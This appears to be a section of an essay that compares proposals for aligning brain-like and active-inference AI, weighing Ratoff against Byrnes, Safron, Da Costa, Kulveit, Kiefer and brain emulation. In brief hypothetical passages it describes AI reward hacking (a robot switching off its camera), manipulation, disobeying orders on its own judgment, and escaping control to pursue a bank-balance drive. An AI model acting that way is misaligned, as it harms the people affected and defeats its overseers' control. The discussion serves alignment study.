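Language models are also relevant to Ratoff's premise that general AI will have a predictive processing architecture. Developers train them by backpropagation, which sends the error in a network's output back through all its layers in one coordinated pass. In a predictive coding network, each layer adjusts itself using only its own errors and those of its neighbours, as the brain does according to the theory.

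These networks have improved quickly, but they remain small. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the first one trained on full-size images from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The network has ten layers, and its five best guesses left out the right label 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

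Depth is the main obstacle because the error signal shrinks at every layer it crosses, as Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) explain in *Error Highways*. If each step passes on a tenth of the signal, a layer ten steps from the output at first receives a ten-billionth of it. They added direct connections from the output to the inner layers, which let them train networks of 128 layers, though only on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) gave each layer a running record of its past errors and matched backpropagation at up to 128 layers, again on simple image tasks. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, shortened the path the error travels by arranging the network on a grid with shortcuts, and tested it on similar images.

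Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) ran the largest language test of predictive coding so far, described in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*. They joined a shallow network into a loop so that signals could pass through the same few layers repeatedly. Their language model has 8.7 million parameters and was trained on 48 million tokens. The models that Tice and colleagues built for research have about 800 times as many parameters and were trained on more than 11,000 times as much text. This gap makes it hard to believe that predictive coding is currently the easiest route to general AI. A breakthrough could still come, but developers have already found another way to build very capable systems.

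Even a breakthrough might not help Ratoff much. Salvatori and Forasassi prove that, under certain conditions, their looped network settles on the same output as a conventional network with the same parameters, and that its training approximates the conventional network's training. Under those conditions, developers could probably train the same harmful behaviour into either network. Ratoff could broaden the premise to cover any AI that learns by predicting. That would make it far more plausible, because language models learn this way. But the claim that such systems come to share human morals would then have to hold for language models too, and training on a few thousand bad answers was enough to make several of them misbehave.

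## Other proposals for aligning brain-like AI

Other researchers who expect AI to resemble the brain disagree with Ratoff about how it would get its values. Their views can be compared on where an AI's motivations come from, whether alignment arises without special design, and what developers would have to build. Ratoff thinks that motivations come from predictions, that general intelligence with a predictive architecture is enough to make those motivations moral, and that developers therefore don't need to build anything else.

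### Learned knowledge and innate drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives nearly the opposite answers in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), revised in 2026. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up over 90% of the brain, learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. Genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

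In *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, Byrnes explains why a brain needs both subsystems. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is about to catch a mouse, and a mouse that had to learn this by experience might die before it did. Genes can't attach an escape reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex forms its own categories and nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent birds. The brainstem therefore has its own cruder visual system, which connects directly to a circuit for running away.

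The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem by sending it rewards. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, squirrels and humans have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status. More specific goals develop from these innate drives. For example, people come to want to get out of debt because of their innate drives and what they have learned about money, even though nobody has an innate drive to get out of debt and the brainstem has no concept of debt.

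Byrnes holds that all human motivation, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem. Without it, the cortex could only build a model of the world. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start "fighting for justice".

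Ratoff could reply that MuZero is the wrong comparison, because in active inference predictions drive action without a separate reward. Byrnes's example of high-functioning sociopaths is harder to answer. They can understand people well and correctly explain what honour or justice requires, but this understanding doesn't motivate them. Many presumably grew up among mostly decent people, so if an intelligent predictor became moral by observing such people, they should have become moral too. Ratoff could say that sociopaths don't treat other people's conduct as evidence about their own, but then something besides intelligence and prediction must explain why everyone else does.

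Byrnes also argues that sociopaths show general intelligence doesn't require normal social instincts. An AGI would probably need a few innate drives, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech, at least early in training, but it could do without those behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. Since nobody knows in detail how the brain produces these social drives, Byrnes expects developers to leave them out and add whatever drives suit their purposes.

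One such drive might be to increase the balance of a particular bank account. This would work well until the AI was clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank. An AI with this drive would also have a reason to escape human control, since people might stop it. Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part theory of the brain, is much less worried, because a cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself, so whether an AGI is safe depends on the drives that developers attach to it.

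Byrnes's main proposal is to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Researchers would work out what information the relevant circuits receive, what signals they send, and how those signals lead to moral behaviour over a lifetime of learning. Developers could then give an AI similar drives. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, and others that control aggression, which gives some reason for hope.

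A difficulty is that the Steering Subsystem has no access to the concepts involved. If a friend loses a job, the cortex can work out why this is bad news, but the circuit that produces sympathy has no representation of jobs. Byrnes has proposed partial explanations of how the two connect, but still considers designing a caring AI an unsolved problem. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, social instincts may be spread across more of the brain and be harder to isolate.

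Even complete success would help only developers who chose to include the instincts. Ratoff wanted protection against people who wouldn't include them, and Byrnes's account suggests that brain-like architecture doesn't provide that protection.

### Active inference designs

Safron and colleagues (2022), in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, are closer to Ratoff. They think active inference could help prevent highly intelligent agents from having values incompatible with ours, because intelligence and values are "entangled (rather than orthogonal)" in agents that use it. But they would rely on a kind of upbringing as well as architecture.

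Safron and colleagues' agent would have a model of itself and the world, and would learn to infer what others think and to make decisions with them. It would repeatedly choose plans and learn preferences that influence its later choices. They expect this process to produce "value cores", fairly stable patterns that the agent returns to in its imagination and actions, much like an adult's settled character. Alignment researchers often worry about systems developing their own goals during training, but Safron and colleagues see this as promising because people develop their goals in a similar way.

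In a related 2022 preprint, Safron, Sheikhbahaee and others call the approach "socioemotional value learning". According to *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, an essay that draws on the preprint, they also suggest using social pressure to help keep AI predictable. Human groups do something similar when they exclude rebels or push them to conform.

A process that stabilises good values could stabilise bad ones just as well. The simulated agent that learned to prefer obstacles because it kept meeting them is a small example. Social pressure works on people partly because they need others and dislike being excluded, and a powerful AI might do neither. The abstract of the value-cores paper describes how such agents could develop but reports no test of whether they acquire human values.

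Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose that an AI should infer each person's preferences and then act on them. Since an agent's model of the world in active inference includes its preferences, an AI that worked out a person's model from what they see and do would learn what they want. Da Costa and colleagues define the person's wellbeing by how well events fit that model:

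wellbeing = log P(d), and harm = −log P(d)

Here d is the data the person receives, and P(d) is the probability their model gives it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a quiet evening and 0.1 to a noisy one. A quiet evening then has a harm of 0.11 and a noisy one 2.30, so an AI that minimised harm would keep the noise down. Because expected free energy also penalises uncertainty, the AI would have a reason to ask the person questions first.

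Da Costa and colleagues use this to sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm. They expect that a robot with this preference would learn to obey orders, because disobedience also causes harm as they define it. However, it might disobey when it predicted that doing so would leave people better off. They suggest limiting what such an AI can do until it understands people well enough.

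Researchers have implemented only parts of this alignment proposal. A system called AXIOM learns models of objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of interaction. In psychiatry, researchers routinely compare several models to find the one that best explains a patient's choices. But an agent that can learn the models of people who differ from it "remains to be developed", so nobody has tested the full proposal.

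Even an accurate understanding of people would not be enough, because, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could use it to manipulate them. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the difference between understanding and caring. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to keep their own internal states healthy in three simple environments. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state. Others had a state directly coupled to their partner's, so the partner's distress affected their own wellbeing. Agents learned to help their partners only when their states were coupled.

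These were simple agents that learned from rewards, so the result doesn't refute Ratoff. It does count against the idea that an agent will help others once it understands their needs. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction within active inference, by scoring each plan with

G(social) = (1 − λ) × G(self) + λ × G(other)

where G is expected free energy, lower scores are better, and λ is the weight the agent gives to the other's welfare. Suppose that sharing food scores 3 for the agent and 1 for its partner, and that taking all of it scores 1 for the agent and 6 for its partner. If λ is 0, sharing scores 3 and taking scores 1, so the agent takes the food. If λ is 0.5, the scores are 2 and 3.5, so it shares. The agent predicts its partner's situation equally well in both cases, and λ alone makes the difference. A bad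 actor could set λ to 0 and still have an AI that understood its victims perfectly.

### When people expect to fail

Before Ratoff's paper appeared, Jan Kulveit had drawn a less hopeful conclusion from predictive processing. Many alignment methods try to infer people's values from their choices. This is easiest if beliefs and values are separate, because an observer can then use what someone believed and chose to work out what they wanted. Kulveit argues that if motivations work through the same predictive models as beliefs, separating the two may be nearly impossible.

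Kulveit's main example is a person who brings about the failure they predict. A job seeker, for example, might expect rejection so firmly that they prepare badly for interviews. An AI that inferred their values from their behaviour might conclude that they wanted to be rejected.

The definition of harm that Da Costa and colleagues propose has the same problem. If the person's model gives rejection a probability of 0.9 and a job offer 0.1, rejection has a harm of 0.11 and an offer has a harm of 2.30. An AI that minimised harm would then help them stay unemployed. Da Costa and colleagues could reply that the AI should serve the person's deeper expectation of a good life. But the AI would then need to know which expectations express wishes and which are only forecasts, and Kulveit argues that this may be very hard to tell.

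Another problem, according to Kulveit, is that a mind may consist of many subsystems that want different things, so an AI could get different answers by phrasing its questions differently. Kulveit adds that people form preferences partly by imagining what others want, which makes it risky to study one person alone, and therefore suggests trying to learn values from, say, five people who interact closely.

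How serious this problem is depends on how human brains work. Since any set of utilities can be rewritten as priors, predictive processing is also compatible with consistent preferences that an observer could infer. Kulveit put only 60% credence on active inference as a basic mechanism of the mind. But if Kulveit is right, predictive processing makes human values harder to identify, even though it was Ratoff's reason to hope that AI would absorb them.

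### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid this problem by copying a person's values without anyone having to identify them first. Researchers would scan someone's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. If the copy were accurate, it would have that person's memories, character and concern for others from the start. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

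The great advantage of emulating a person's brain is that developers would not need a correct theory of motivation. They could copy the circuits behind sympathy without understanding them, which would avoid the hardest part of Byrnes's proposal. The emulation would remember being human, so it would not have to decide whether human behaviour was evidence about its own. People could also judge how it was likely to behave from the original person's life.

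That evidence would be least reliable in the most important cases. A kind and honest teacher might behave differently as ten thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed. The emulation would also keep learning, so its values could change. An imperfect scan might damage social instincts but leave intelligence intact, and the existence of sociopaths suggests that this combination is possible. Bad actors could still copy someone ruthless or alter the drives in a kind person's emulation. If the emulation were conscious, its owner could make it suffer.

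Research towards emulation could create another danger before it succeeds. If Byrnes is right, someone who worked out how the cortex learns could build a powerful AI without understanding the human drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Partial progress might therefore produce a system that has human-like intelligence but lacks human concern for others.

### Kiefer's objection to digital minds

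Kiefer (2025) raises a more basic doubt in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that simulated agents have no motivation of their own, even if their programs minimise free energy. On this view, copying the mathematics of active inference would not be enough to create a system that values anything, even if an ordinary digital computer ran a perfect emulation.

The argument depends on entropy, which is roughly the variety of states a system might be in. A living thing is always changing at small scales, and its genes, anatomy and past learning constrain those changes. Minimising free energy amounts to maximising entropy within these constraints. Kiefer thinks random variation in an animal's brain cells contributes directly to variation in what the animal believes and wants, so its own physical activity gives rise to its actions.

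A digital computer works only if small physical fluctuations have no effect on its calculations. Its behaviour therefore depends on a program that someone imposed on the hardware. Kiefer compares it to a sign made of flaming letters. The shape of the letters carries the message, any other source of light would work as well, and the fire could burn in any other shape.

According to Kiefer, this explains why AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards. A cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess might turn off its camera. People also cheat their reward systems, for example by taking drugs, but they can decide to change their habits and even some of their basic drives. Kiefer thinks a simulated agent, like the paperclip maximiser, has no grounds for changing its goals.

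The weakest step in Kiefer's argument is the inference that a digital agent has no motivation of its own because physical noise plays no part in its decisions. Every program has some fixed rules, but brains also obey fixed physical laws, and people still have desires. A program can also simulate random variation and change most of its own settings as it learns. Kiefer needs to explain why the physical source of the variation matters if a simulated source would produce the same behaviour. Whether a harmful AI truly wanted to harm people would also make little difference to its victims.

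Kiefer replies that alignment can't be trusted if a system only appears to be a coherent agent, because it may behave differently in new situations. This is a good reason for caution, but living agents with real motives can also behave unexpectedly.

Kiefer proposes building AI on hardware whose physical variation is part of how the AI thinks. Small-scale experiments with such hardware exist, though Kiefer urges great caution about creating complex artificial life. These systems could not copy knowledge as easily as digital computers do, which might limit how powerful they became. But they could have motives without having good ones. Kiefer admits that on this account even plankton are "deeply aligned with human beings", and that agreement on particular values also depends on such things as culture and learning history. Kiefer hopes that an agent complex enough to reflect, with no deep compulsion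 towards any course of action, would resemble a wise person, but such an agent might equally have no firm commitment to avoiding harm.

The proposals answer the three questions as follows:

| Proposal | Source of motivations | Does alignment arise without special design? | What developers would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratoff | Predictions learned from people | Yes | A general intelligence with a predictive architecture |
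| Byrnes | Innate drives, which learning develops into goals | No | Artificial versions of human social instincts |
| Safron and colleagues | Preferences that form through experience with others | Partly, but it also needs the right upbringing | Agents that develop stable values in a social setting |
| Da Costa and colleagues | Expectations in the agent's model of the world | No | Agents that infer people's preferences and act on them |
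| Kiefer | Physical variation within a living system's constraints | Only in a very general sense | Hardware whose physical variation is part of its thinking |
| Whole brain emulation | The brain of a particular person | Yes, if the copy is accurate and the person is trustworthy | A detailed brain scan and a computer that can run it |
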